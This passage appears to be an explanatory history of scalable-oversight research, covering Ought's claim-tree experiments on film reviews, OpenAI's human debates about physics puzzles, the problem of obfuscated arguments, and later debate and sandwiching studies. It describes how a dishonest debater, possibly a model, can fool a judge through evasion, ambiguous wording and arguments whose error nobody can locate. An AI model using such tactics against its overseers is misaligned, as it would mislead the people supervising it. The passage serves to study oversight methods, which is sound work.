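Ought's staff also had to spend much of their time working out what to test. Stuhlmüller wrote in 2019 that it is easy to do busywork that reveals nothing about the question of interest. He deliberately kept the early experiments small and changed them from week to week, and he thought scaling up any of the earlier versions would have been a mistake. In June 2019 he said the design then in use had taken about six months of changes to reach.

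In Ought's *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in August 2022, the staff recalled that choosing a task had felt about as hard as choosing a method for dividing it up. They had considered essays, SAT questions, film reviews and forecasts. When an experiment failed, they often couldn't tell whether the method was at fault or whether a simpler task would have tested it better. Their findings seemed brittle and depended heavily on the task. Hiring more participants would have given Ought more games to study, but it wouldn't have helped the staff tell whether the method or the task had caused a failure.

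## Judging arguments about film reviews one step at a time

After the music-review game, Ought stopped asking participants to invent their own questions. Its staff wrote short arguments about film reviews and gave each step to judges who could see neither the review nor the other steps. William Saunders and five colleagues at Ought reported the results in January 2020, in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. The judges caught some of the bad arguments, but Ought could not show that splitting an argument into more steps improved the verdicts.

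### Claim trees

Each trial started with a random review from the website of the film critic Roger Ebert. An Ought employee, acting as the expert, read the whole review and wrote a *root claim* about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90 per cent sure whether the claim was true, and this opinion counted as the right answer. Even if the claim was false, the same expert then argued for it by building a *claim tree* of subclaims and short supporting quotations from the review. A second expert added rebuttals, which also had to be quotations. For example, if a supporting quotation sounded like praise only because it was out of context, the second expert could add the sarcastic sentence that followed it.

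Every tree came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they saw the root claim with quotations for and against it. Depth 2 added subclaims between the root claim and the quotations, and different people judged different steps. Some saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated the probability that it was true. Others saw the root claim, the subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated the probability that the root claim was true if all the subclaims were. The average depth-2 tree had 4.2 steps, one from the subclaims to the root claim and the rest each from quotations to a subclaim.

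At least four people judged each step, and Ought took a chosen percentile of their answers. For example, if four judges said 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the 25th percentile was 17.5 per cent. The step passed if this figure was above a chosen threshold, and the argument passed only if all its steps did. This rule makes sense when a conclusion needs every premise, but it is too strict when three subclaims each support the conclusion separately, because the argument could still hold without one of them.

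In debate, the judge usually reads the whole exchange before picking a winner. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on later experiments with people, describes a similar set-up in which the debaters could quote from a story that the judge could not read. Those judges followed the full debate and did significantly better than judges who heard from a single adviser. At depth 2 of Ought's study, nobody was supposed to see the whole argument, which made it a test of factored cognition.

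### Accuracy at each depth

Ought built 51 trees and analysed the 49 for which every step had at least four judgments. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. The judges made 2,722 judgments in total, including 1,552 on the 207 steps of the depth-2 trees.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
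| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

(The first two rows add up to 51, apparently because they include the two trees that Ought otherwise left out.)

*Precision* is the share of accepted claims that were true, *recall* is the share of true claims that the method accepted, and *accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that were right. Ought cared most about precision because, if the verdicts served as rewards in training, accepting a false claim would teach a model to mislead people. So for each depth, Ought looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80 per cent.

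The depth-2 judges' accuracy of 0.69 is less impressive when compared with a rule that rejects every claim. That rule would have been correct on 25 of the 49 trees, an accuracy of 0.51, while the judges were correct on 34. The judges still rejected 14 of the 24 true claims.

Ought also chose the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data. It had set a threshold beforehand, based on earlier work, but the set-up had changed too much for that threshold to be useful. The depth-0 results show why choosing afterwards is risky. These judges had no evidence. Their median estimate was 50 per cent for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose between true and false, they were right about only 20 of the 51 claims. Yet at one setting, the method has perfect precision because it accepts just two claims, both of which happen to be true.

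At depth 2, the best setting was the 1st percentile with a threshold of 23 per cent. With seven or eight judges per step, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest answer anyone gave. An average tree received about 32 judgments, so one judge could get the whole tree rejected by rating a single step at, say, 10 per cent, and the others could not outvote that rating if it was a mistake.

Such a harsh rule worked best because the judges tended to believe what they read. For most steps, their average estimate was above 50 per cent, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. Their estimates for the same step also varied widely, which made the results very sensitive to the settings. Raising the threshold from 23 to 29 per cent lost one true claim and lowered accuracy to 0.67. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50, accuracy was 0.59, and with the median and a threshold of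 75 it was 0.55. In both cases, two in five accepted claims were false.

One comparison gives better evidence that the judges noticed a real difference between the trees for true and false claims. At the 25th percentile, nine of the 25 trees for false claims had a step below 25 per cent, compared with one of the 24 trees for true claims. If Ought had rejected only these ten trees, accuracy would have been 0.65, close to the best result, but the method would have accepted the other 16 false claims.

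### No clear gain from a second level

The comparison between depth 0 and depth 1 reveals little about factored cognition, because a depth-1 tree has only one step and each judge sees the entire argument. It shows that people who have read a few quotations judge a review better than people who have read nothing. The judging is divided only at depth 2, where the method accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim than at depth 1. Ought said its results did not show whether depths 1 and 2 differed significantly.

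The small difference is more disappointing because depth-2 trees had several advantages. Ought had told the experts to write claims that depth-2 trees would support best. Judges of the final step saw up to 400 characters of subclaims, while depth-1 judges saw 200 characters of quotations, although some of the extra text was uninformative standard wording. A depth-2 tree could also quote more of the review, on average about three times as much as a depth-1 tree if each subclaim had 200 characters of quotations.

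This matters for HCH because a huge tree is worth imitating only if each new level improves the answers. In the 2018 presentation, Ought expected the root answer to become "increasingly correct and helpful" as the tree grew. If a second level doesn't help, we have little reason to expect a tenth to help much, and a model trained to imitate the deeper tree would be no better than the one before it.

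However, about 50 trees are too few to rule out a benefit. Suppose the true accuracies were 0.65 and 0.69, as in the table. Ought would then have needed roughly 2,200 trees per depth, assuming different claims at each depth, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. At the study's number of judgments per tree, that comes to about 85,000 judgments, 31 times as many as Ought collected.

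A large benefit would have been much easier to detect. If a second level raised accuracy from 0.65 to 0.80, about 135 trees at each depth and about 5,200 judgments would have been enough. At five minutes per judgment and $25 an hour, the judging would have cost about $11,000. Ought could have afforded this, although its staff would also have had to write the trees. Ought also pointed out that depths 1 and 2 may be too close together to differ much. A deeper tree might have been a better test.

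### Longer arguments and the weakest step

One weak step is enough to reject an argument, so errors compound here as they do in a music-review tree. If each step of a sound argument passes with probability 0.95, independently of the others, about 81 per cent of four-step arguments pass, but only about 12 per cent of 42-step arguments do.

The film-review judges passed fewer than 95 per cent of steps. They accepted 10 of the 24 true claims, or 42 per cent, and the average tree had 4.2 steps. If all steps were equally likely to pass, the pass rate *p* must satisfy *p*⁴·² = 0.42, which gives about 0.81, so the judges rejected nearly one in five steps of the arguments they should have accepted.

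We can extend this to deeper trees by assuming that every claim above the lowest level has 3.2 subclaims, the average in Ought's depth-2 trees.

| Depth | Steps | Sound arguments accepted if 95% of steps pass | Sound arguments accepted if 81% of steps pass | Pass rate per step needed to accept 42% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 81% | 42% | 81% |
| 3 | 14 | 48% | 5% | 94% |
| 4 | 47 | 9% | 0.005% | 98% |
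| 5 | 152 | 0.04% | practically none | 99.4% |

Under these assumptions, judges who wrongly rejected only about one step in 175 in the depth-5 trees that Ought hoped to build would do no better on true claims than the judges in the study. Judges would also reject more false claims in deeper trees, partly because there are more steps at which someone might object, rightly or wrongly. A higher rejection rate for false claims would therefore be an improvement only if judges still accepted true claims.

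The pass rate of 0.81 depends on the cut-off. Under a milder rule, which rejects a tree only if the 25th percentile for some step is below 25 per cent, 23 of the 24 true claims pass, which corresponds to a pass rate of about 99 per cent per step. But the same rule also accepts 16 of the 25 false claims. Ought lacked a setting that accepted sound steps and rejected unsound ones.

The steps were probably not independent either. One expert wrote each tree, and an ambiguous root claim or a careless choice of quotations could make several steps fail at once. If the failures are concentrated in a few trees, more of the long arguments have no failed steps than the table suggests.

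Adding steps does not always make reasoning less reliable. Roush (2013), in *Justification and the Growth of Error*, describes the widely held view that the potential for error grows with every step, just as a longer list of conditions is less likely to be entirely true. But checking a proof or consulting an expert also adds steps, and people generally think these make reasoning more reliable. One way to reconcile the two is to let a check correct a mistake, so that it does not become another condition the conclusion depends on. In Ought's best setting at depth 2, each check did become another condition, because the verdict rested on the lowest answer. An extra judge could easily cause a sound step to be rejected but could hardly ever prevent its rejection.

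Developers of automatic fact-checkers that use language models to split up claims have run into related problems. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) describes one method that accepts a claim only if all its parts hold, and warns that a bad split can lead to the wrong verdict even if the checker judges every part correctly. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that earlier studies found splitting claims did not consistently help with texts of different lengths or checkers of different strengths. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) uses a less strict rule, in which a language model receives the original claim and the verdicts on its parts, some of them wrong, and gives an overall verdict. It did not compare this rule with requiring every part to hold.

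### Lost context and ordinary mistakes

To find out why the method failed, Ought examined the errors the method made with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50. Ought counted 12 true claims that the method rejected and nine false claims that it accepted, although the published precision implies eight false claims.

One of the false claims was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and said that the film "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these words may well picture teenagers, but the reviewer was describing immature adults. Other parts of the review make this clear, such as a mention that one activist is a college graduate, but the second expert could not fit enough of these clues into a 200-character rebuttal.

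The wording matches a review of the 2013 film *The East*. The line about rich kids is part of the reviewer's complaint that the film relies on clichés about activists. The sentences around it mention friends, families and one character's "daddy issues", so a longer extract might have made the mistake more likely.

Ought described this type of error in terms of probabilities. Given only the quotation, the false claim looks more likely than not:

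P(claim | quotation) > 0.6

Given the whole review as well, it looks very unlikely:

P(claim | quotation, review) < 0.1

Sometimes a slightly longer quotation, of about 300 characters, would have corrected the impression. In other cases, the relevant context was scattered across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

The judges accepted another false claim for a different reason. The claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached a worldwide audience despite a ban in China. The four subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese communism and its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading. None of them established that the political statement was what the reviewer wanted people to see, and the reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed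 this gap, and the second expert could not point it out because no quotation from the review showed it. The gap was visible in the argument itself, so a rebuttal in the expert's own words might have exposed it.

Some of the true claims that the method rejected depended on an impression built up over a whole passage. In one paragraph, a reviewer describes a film about Ruth, a decent woman who keeps running into small cruelties. She deals with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, sits in traffic behind a truck belching black smoke, and has the plot of her new book spoiled by a stranger in a bar. The paragraph as a whole is favourable, but no single sentence shows much about the film's quality. The full paragraph is about 750 characters long, nearly four times what the expert could quote.

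Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases. An expert could write a separate subclaim for each scene, such as "the reviewer sympathises with Ruth in the bar". But someone would still have to decide whether the subclaims add up to praise, without having felt the effect of the original paragraph. A larger tree would also have more steps that could fail.

Ought thought that many of the errors had simpler causes. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the trees, such as overly specific subclaims and poorly defined root claims, contributed to eight of the 12 wrongly rejected claims. Overlooked gaps in the evidence contributed to eight of the nine wrongly accepted claims, and so did overly complicated steps. Ought proposed having several people review each root claim before anyone builds its tree, giving experts and judges more practice and feedback, and simplifying the steps, but it had not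 tried any of these remedies. Simpler steps would also require larger trees, which would make the compounding of errors worse unless the judges became much more reliable.

Ought's lists of causes also show roughly how often splitting up the context contributed to errors. Indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to six of the wrongly rejected claims, and ambiguous or figurative quotations contributed to three of the wrongly accepted ones. But for eight of these nine trees, Ought lists another cause besides the loss of context, such as an unclear claim or a poor rebuttal, so nobody can tell how many of the errors better preparation would have prevented.

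### Other flaws and the next experiment

The choice of claims limits how far the results apply. The experts worked for Ought, knew what the experiment was for, and wrote each root claim with its tree in mind. The small trees also forced them to choose claims that were close to the text. An expert might also argue less skilfully for a false claim than for a true one. If so, the judges were detecting half-hearted arguments, and the method might do worse against a determined liar. Ought recommended that future experimenters choose the claims separately from the trees and check for this kind of bias.

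Isolation between the steps was also imperfect. Ought had too few participants to give every step of a tree to different people, so some judged several steps of the same tree. Ought tried to avoid this. It also asked participants whether they had seen something that could influence them, and excluded their judgments if they had. No one saw both the depth-1 and the depth-2 version of a tree.

The wording of the instructions changed slightly as data came in, but Ought did not think this mattered much. The number of judgments per step also varied, which could matter more at the 1st percentile, since a step with ten judges is more likely to get one very low answer than a step with four.

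According to its *What we do and why* (2019), Ought had already recruited a board of ten academics to review its experiments. The next study was to fix its analysis in advance, give judges at every level the same amount of text, and draw on a larger pool of participants. A rebuttal could be a claim with its own quotations and rebuttal. In the long run, Ought wanted people with no knowledge of a field to be able to spot-check complex arguments by experts in that field.

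Because judges disagreed widely, Ought suggested clearer instructions and perhaps an easier task, such as judging arguments about arithmetic. Arithmetic involves no irony or tone, and every step has a definite answer, so any remaining disagreement would probably come from the instructions or the judges' skill. But this test would not include the difficulty with Ruth's story, where the evidence is a paragraph that loses much of its meaning when someone splits it up.

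## Human debates about physics questions

Ought had suggested an easier task with definite answers, such as arithmetic, for its next experiment. A small team at OpenAI had already turned to physics. In the second half of 2019, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving ran debates in which people who understood a physics problem argued for different answers before a judge who did not. They fixed several weaknesses in the format, but in 2020 Barnes and Christiano described one they could not fix, which also affects iterated amplification.

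### One path through the tree

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, trains two models to argue for different answers while a judge picks the winner. It is a way to get the answer from a tree like HCH in far fewer steps. If everyone asks two subquestions, a tree with a hundred levels needs about 10³⁰ people, but a debate on the same question needs only a hundred steps. One debater gives an answer and the two subanswers that support it. The other says which subanswer is wrong, and the debate moves down to that one. At the bottom, the judge checks a single small claim, and whoever is right about it wins the debate.

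In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Irving described amplification and debate as ways to evaluate a large computation faster than by following every branch. He added that a bias shared by everyone in the tree, such as wanting to believe that a new safety scheme works, could distort the verdict however well the debaters argued, although some formats might resist some kinds of bias.

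The honest debater has to know which branch contains the mistake, as under Ought's *Most Interesting Branch* rule. The 2018 proposal assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who always know. With such debaters, a judge with limited time can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. People and real models have limited computing power, so they don't always know where the mistake is.

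### Experts, lay judges and a target of 90 per cent

The first debates, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*, looked much like ordinary arguments, with debaters taking turns to write up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and compare their accuracy with that of people who had seen no arguments or only one explanation, which might be right or wrong. But the workers hurried, so the team found clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters. Even when these judges spent about an hour on a debate, the results were unreliable.

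After that, the team stopped trying to measure small improvements. It wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate, and participants to feel that the dishonest side was at a fundamental disadvantage. A few debates were enough to show that a format fell short of these goals, whereas a comparison with a baseline needs a lot of data. But the team's two reports give no success rate, so we can't tell how close the judges came.

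The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that test understanding more than calculation. In one, the reader must work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because the floating cube displaces its own weight of water and the meltwater fills exactly that space. The team looked for questions that the debaters could answer reliably but attentive judges often got wrong, and that had no single decisive argument. A puzzle about slinky springs was unsuitable because, although videos show clearly what the spring does, neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily explain why.

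The team had also tried questions about a text that the judge could not read, as in Ought's evaluation game. Physics was harder because the judge lacked the concepts as well as the facts. This gap is also closer to the one facing someone who supervises a model with superhuman expertise.

### Evasion, then ambiguity

In the early debates, the dishonest side often won by evading questions. A debater who did not want to answer a question pretended not to understand it or asked another one in return. The judge lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and both sides ended up repeating their most compelling points.

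The team responded by giving debates a fixed structure. Each debater supports a position with two to four short claims and then lists objections to the other side's argument. A debater can accept or challenge an objection. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round, and the winner of the last round wins the debate. To be conservative, the team let the malicious debater choose which objection to pursue.

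Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with the number of primes up to 20. The honest debater says eight and the dishonest one says nine. The honest debater objects that only four of them (2, 3, 5 and 7) are 10 or less, not five, so the next round covers only that claim. The debaters then disagree about whether there are one or two primes between 5 and 10, which anyone can check.

However, the word "between" is ambiguous. If it includes 5, there are two primes, 5 and 7, but the dishonest debater has counted 5 twice, because it is also one of the three primes up to 5. If it excludes 5, there is only one. The dishonest debater can use the first meaning to defend the count of two and the second to defend the total.

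A judge would soon see through this trick in a debate about primes, but not so easily in one about physics. One debater argued that when the air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the tub it floats in overflows. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the tub could overflow only if the combined displacement of the ice and air increased, which it does not. This was hard to explain in 250 characters to someone new to the subject. The judge couldn't simply rule against vague statements either, since honest debaters made them too.

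*Cross-examination* addressed this problem by letting a debater question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made a claim. The copy does not know which part of the argument the debater will attack, so it cannot pick the convenient meaning. If it says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to overflow. If it says that the air counts too, the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. In theory, cross-examination extends the class of problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which is thought to be much larger and includes problems whose solutions take exponential time even to check.

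The rule called for copying a debater, which is impossible with people, so the team approximated it. Debaters told each other in advance what they meant, and if an answer still surprised one side, that side could return to the earlier round and continue from there. This required good faith, since a losing debater could have gone back repeatedly. In a second version, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered the question.

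In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* listed more fixes. Some dishonest debaters dragged out a debate by returning to the same question, so debaters now lost a small part of their score for choosing the next topic. Others exaggerated their confidence. If a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99 per cent looks better than an honest opponent 98 times out of 100. The new scoring rule deducted so many points in the other two cases that honest debaters scored higher on average. To qualify, judges also had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem *wrong*, which selected careful people who didn't know much physics.

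### Errors that nobody can find

An early sign of the unsolved problem came from a debate Barnes played against herself about how far water squirts out of two pipes. She was confident that without friction both jets go equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe must have the higher pressure and the longer jet. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but could not identify the faulty step. Under the rules, an argument stands if the opponent can't show a flaw in it.

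Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with an error that neither debater can locate. In their simplest example, the question is whether RSA-2048, the product of two enormous primes, has any factors besides 1 and itself. The honest debater runs a quick test that shows it does, without finding them, and proves that the test is reliable.

The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims:

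1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.

Both debaters know that at least one claim is false, but neither knows which, so the honest debater has to guess. If the guess is wrong, the debate is about a true claim and the dishonest debater wins. If it is right, the dishonest debater splits the remaining range in two and the honest debater has to guess again. Someone who always guessed right would find the smaller factor in about a thousand steps, but the debaters have no method that comes close to factoring such a number.

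The honest debater can claim that the opponent's argument contains a mistake without being able to locate it. The dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test works, and a lay judge cannot tell whose claim is true.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this particular trick would cause trouble in practice, because a judge might learn to distrust any argument that depends on a hopeless search for factors. They were more worried about the general recipe behind it. A debater defending a false answer looks for a related claim that has about a 50 per cent chance of being true. The claim has to sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if it is true. The debater then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer.

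In logical form, the debater defends a false statement F by asserting A and "A implies F". The first assertion is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. Nobody knows whether A is true, so nobody knows which assertion to attack. The debater can defend each assertion the same way, using a new claim. Each round doubles the number of assertions, but only one is ever false. After ten rounds there are 1,024, so a judge who checks one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the error, and a judge who checks a hundred has about a 10 per cent chance.

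As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such arguments existed for all the physics questions they were studying. The judge could not reject arguments for being long, because honest ones were long as well. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments, and each had reached about 30 claims with less than half of the tree complete. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

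The honest arguments get so long because experts often know an answer through intuition that they can't show to a layperson. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may feel that one approach will turn out messy and another clean. This feeling can be good evidence, but in a debate the physicist has to replace it with explicit steps, and may not know exactly where an opponent's argument goes wrong.

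The evidence for this came from a small group of people who inspected their own arguments. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes answered that nobody had tested this systematically and that she would be excited to see it done. An expert new to the arguments might have found many of the flaws.

### What this means for iterated amplification

Another reader asked how obfuscated arguments affect iterated amplification. Barnes replied that their counterpart there is a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. Without unpacking the entire tree, we can't always distinguish such a decomposition from a good one that leads to the right answer.

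The factoring example shows how this could happen. Someone who wants to know whether a large number is prime divides the numbers up to its square root into a thousand ranges, and asks the model whether each range contains a factor. The model cannot find factors of this size, so it always answers no. If the number is the product of two primes, the model is right about 999 ranges and wrong about one, and the person wrongly concludes that the number is prime. Distillation then trains the next model to give the same wrong answer.

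Voting, which Ought had considered for handling careless mistakes, would not help here because every copy of the model would answer no for the same range. Spot-checking one range would find the error one time in a thousand.

Practice or a better design might have reduced most of the difficulties in Ought's experiments, such as muddled notes, misread questions and missing context. But an obfuscated argument can defeat even people who make no careless mistakes. Decomposition avoids this problem as long as the helpers can answer every question they receive. Barnes and Christiano described the problem as a possible "important quantitative limitation" on both iterated amplification and debate.

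The researchers had hoped to verify any conclusion with an argument whose steps a person can follow, even if the whole argument was impossibly long. They now thought they could trust an argument only if it was short enough for a search to find a single flaw, or so robust that it would fail only if many of its steps were wrong. For example, if an argument fails only when at least half of its 1,024 claims are false, ten random checks will almost certainly expose a failed argument. In complexity terms, the range of problems debate could handle had shrunk from NEXP to MA, which is roughly the conclusions for which a debater can write a complete proof of manageable length. For those, the debaters could simply write out the proof and let a model trained to imitate a human check every line.

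Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind. To supervise a model that makes such decisions, people would have to find a class of arguments in which debaters reliably spot flaws, or find reasons to trust what the model has learned from data. Christiano was exploring the second approach under the name *learning the prior*. Barnes and Christiano wrote that machine-learning experiments or theory were probably better ways to investigate this than human experiments. People are also poor substitutes for models in such experiments because, as Barnes pointed out, a model might be good at building obfuscated arguments even if people are not.

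The debates had uncovered a specific problem that more debates of the same kind were unlikely to solve. That is a reason to stop human experiments that has little to do with their cost. Barnes planned a separate post on the consequences for iterated amplification. A later reader could not find that post and asked whether this problem was the main reason interest in iterated amplification had declined, but got no answer.

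### Debate with probabilities

The first theoretical reply, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), dropped the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. Its protocols let the honest side win with a manageable amount of computation. But the debaters have to write out the full argument, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. This is like requiring a programmer to document every line of code so thoroughly that the documentation already answers any possible criticism.

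Their own protocol still follows only one path through the tree but gives the debaters different jobs. The *prover*, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims. The *estimator*, Bob, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, without having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. She earns points if she is right and loses points if she is wrong. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

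An obfuscated argument now gains Alice very little. Suppose she presents ten subclaims, and both players know that one is false but not which. Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he will be off by about one point. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she earns almost nothing. She could do better only if she knew where the mistake was.

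Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. If Alice is dishonest, Bob can keep her average reward close to zero without using much more computation than she does, even if her argument is obfuscated. If Alice is honest, she can always secure a positive reward, provided she knows the answers to her own subclaims and her argument is *stable*.

Stability means that small errors in the subclaims cause only small errors in the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability of ρε, where ρ is a fixed number:

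P(conclusion wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

For example, suppose that two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. The majority disappears if a quarter of the favourable studies are flawed, so ρ is 4. In a chain of ten steps that all have to hold, a 1 per cent chance of error at each step can add up to 10 per cent, so ρ is 10. The protocol takes less work than checking the whole argument only if ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims.

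Even for stable arguments, the honest prover is guaranteed a reward of only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096 of a point, when the last round is worth at most one point. Training would have to pick up this small difference. The bound on Bob's computation also grows more than eightfold with each additional subclaim per step, so Alice can split each claim into only a few parts.

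In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a corrected version of the theorem, their main result. The error came from how they had defined stability.

Barnes was impressed by the technical work when it appeared in June 2025, but she did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She found the paper's title a bit misleading. Jacob Pfau asked why, since most people who knew about the problem would not have expected an efficient opponent to be able to enforce a guarantee against dishonest arguments. Barnes replied that a judge can always be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part had been doing this without losing the honest arguments that look the same, and the new protocol rejects those too if they are unstable. She said it did not solve the examples in the 2020 report.

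The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks. Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment, and he and Brown-Cohen wrote that they had not settled whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. They proved that such arguments exist when enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. Barnes accepted that the honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. If so, better tactics could have prevented some of their defeats. But a judge would also need to know that the evidence is independent, since three newspaper reports, for example, are weak support for one another if they all copied the same press release.

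In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a small language model, with about a billion parameters, to play prover and estimator. The models did not learn to argue truthfully. The estimator sometimes failed even to give a valid probability, so the result probably reflects weaknesses in the models more than in the protocol.

### Later debates with people

Other researchers continued to run debates with human judges, mostly about short stories, and the first results were discouraging. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 words. Quotations from the story made them more accurate, but arguments for the two answers did not. The sequel, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer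 Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments and gave selected judges five minutes. The judges were right 72 per cent of the time with the arguments and 75 per cent without them, a difference that was not significant.

In these studies, the judges could look at the story themselves, and nobody could respond to their doubts. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) changed both in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges saw only short quotations from the story, could ask questions, and decided when to stop. The debaters included twelve students from New York University's debate team. Judges picked the right answer in 84 per cent of debates, compared with 74 per cent in *consultancy*, where a single adviser argues for the wrong answer half of the time. Dishonest advisers fooled them 40 per cent of the time.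 The debates were also shorter than the consultancies, and revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story on average.

Most of the remaining errors looked fixable. In 46 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked important evidence, and in a quarter the judge had stopped after one round. But judges who said they were at least 95 per cent sure were right only 88 per cent of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage, with 78 per cent accuracy against 80 for consultancy, partly because GPT-4 argued so badly for wrong answers that judges could often tell when it was lying.

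In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results with models as debaters. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one. Human judges were 88 per cent accurate with debate, 78 per cent with a single adviser (consultancy) and 60 per cent with no help. When models were the judges, their accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as single advisers did.

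The judges in these story debates started without an opinion. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied 507 people, about half of whom began with a false belief about the topic. Rahman and colleagues had also studied people with false beliefs in 2025. The debates were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy made no significant difference. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. The improvement is real, but 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than chance.

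Carro and colleagues got the best result by combining the verdicts of several judges and giving more weight to the confident ones, which raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting judges discuss the debate in a group did not improve accuracy.

| Study | Who argued | Accuracy with debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | 72% | 75% with story and quotations only |
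| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% with one adviser |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% with one adviser |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% with one adviser, 60% with no help |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 49% with one adviser |

The rows are not directly comparable because the questions and the judges' access to the evidence differed. None of the studies reached OpenAI's target of 90 per cent, although Khan and colleagues came close on questions that people who have read the whole story answer with about 89 per cent accuracy or slightly more. More importantly for factored cognition, in every study a single judge followed the whole debate. The studies show that an opponent can help a judge catch a liar, but they provide little evidence about very large arguments, because someone who doubts a claim about a short story can ask for the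 relevant sentence.

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a different kind of study, called *sandwiching*, in which people work directly with a model. Researchers choose a task on which the model knows more than the participants but is less reliable than experts. The participants try to get good answers from the model without expert help, and the experts then score the results. This addresses a problem with Ought's early experiments by letting researchers test whether a method of supervision works before they need it for models that nobody can check.

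In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) made the first attempt, using known answers in place of the experts. Participants chatted with an unreliable assistant while answering exam questions or questions about a story they had five minutes to look at. They scored about ten percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Five people worked on each task, and Bowman and colleagues excluded the best performer from each group because these two did better alone than the model. Nobody told the participants to split up the questions, so the gain isn't evidence about decomposition. But an ordinary chat with a model clearly and measurably helped the remaining eight people, a result Ought had not achieved with many more participants.

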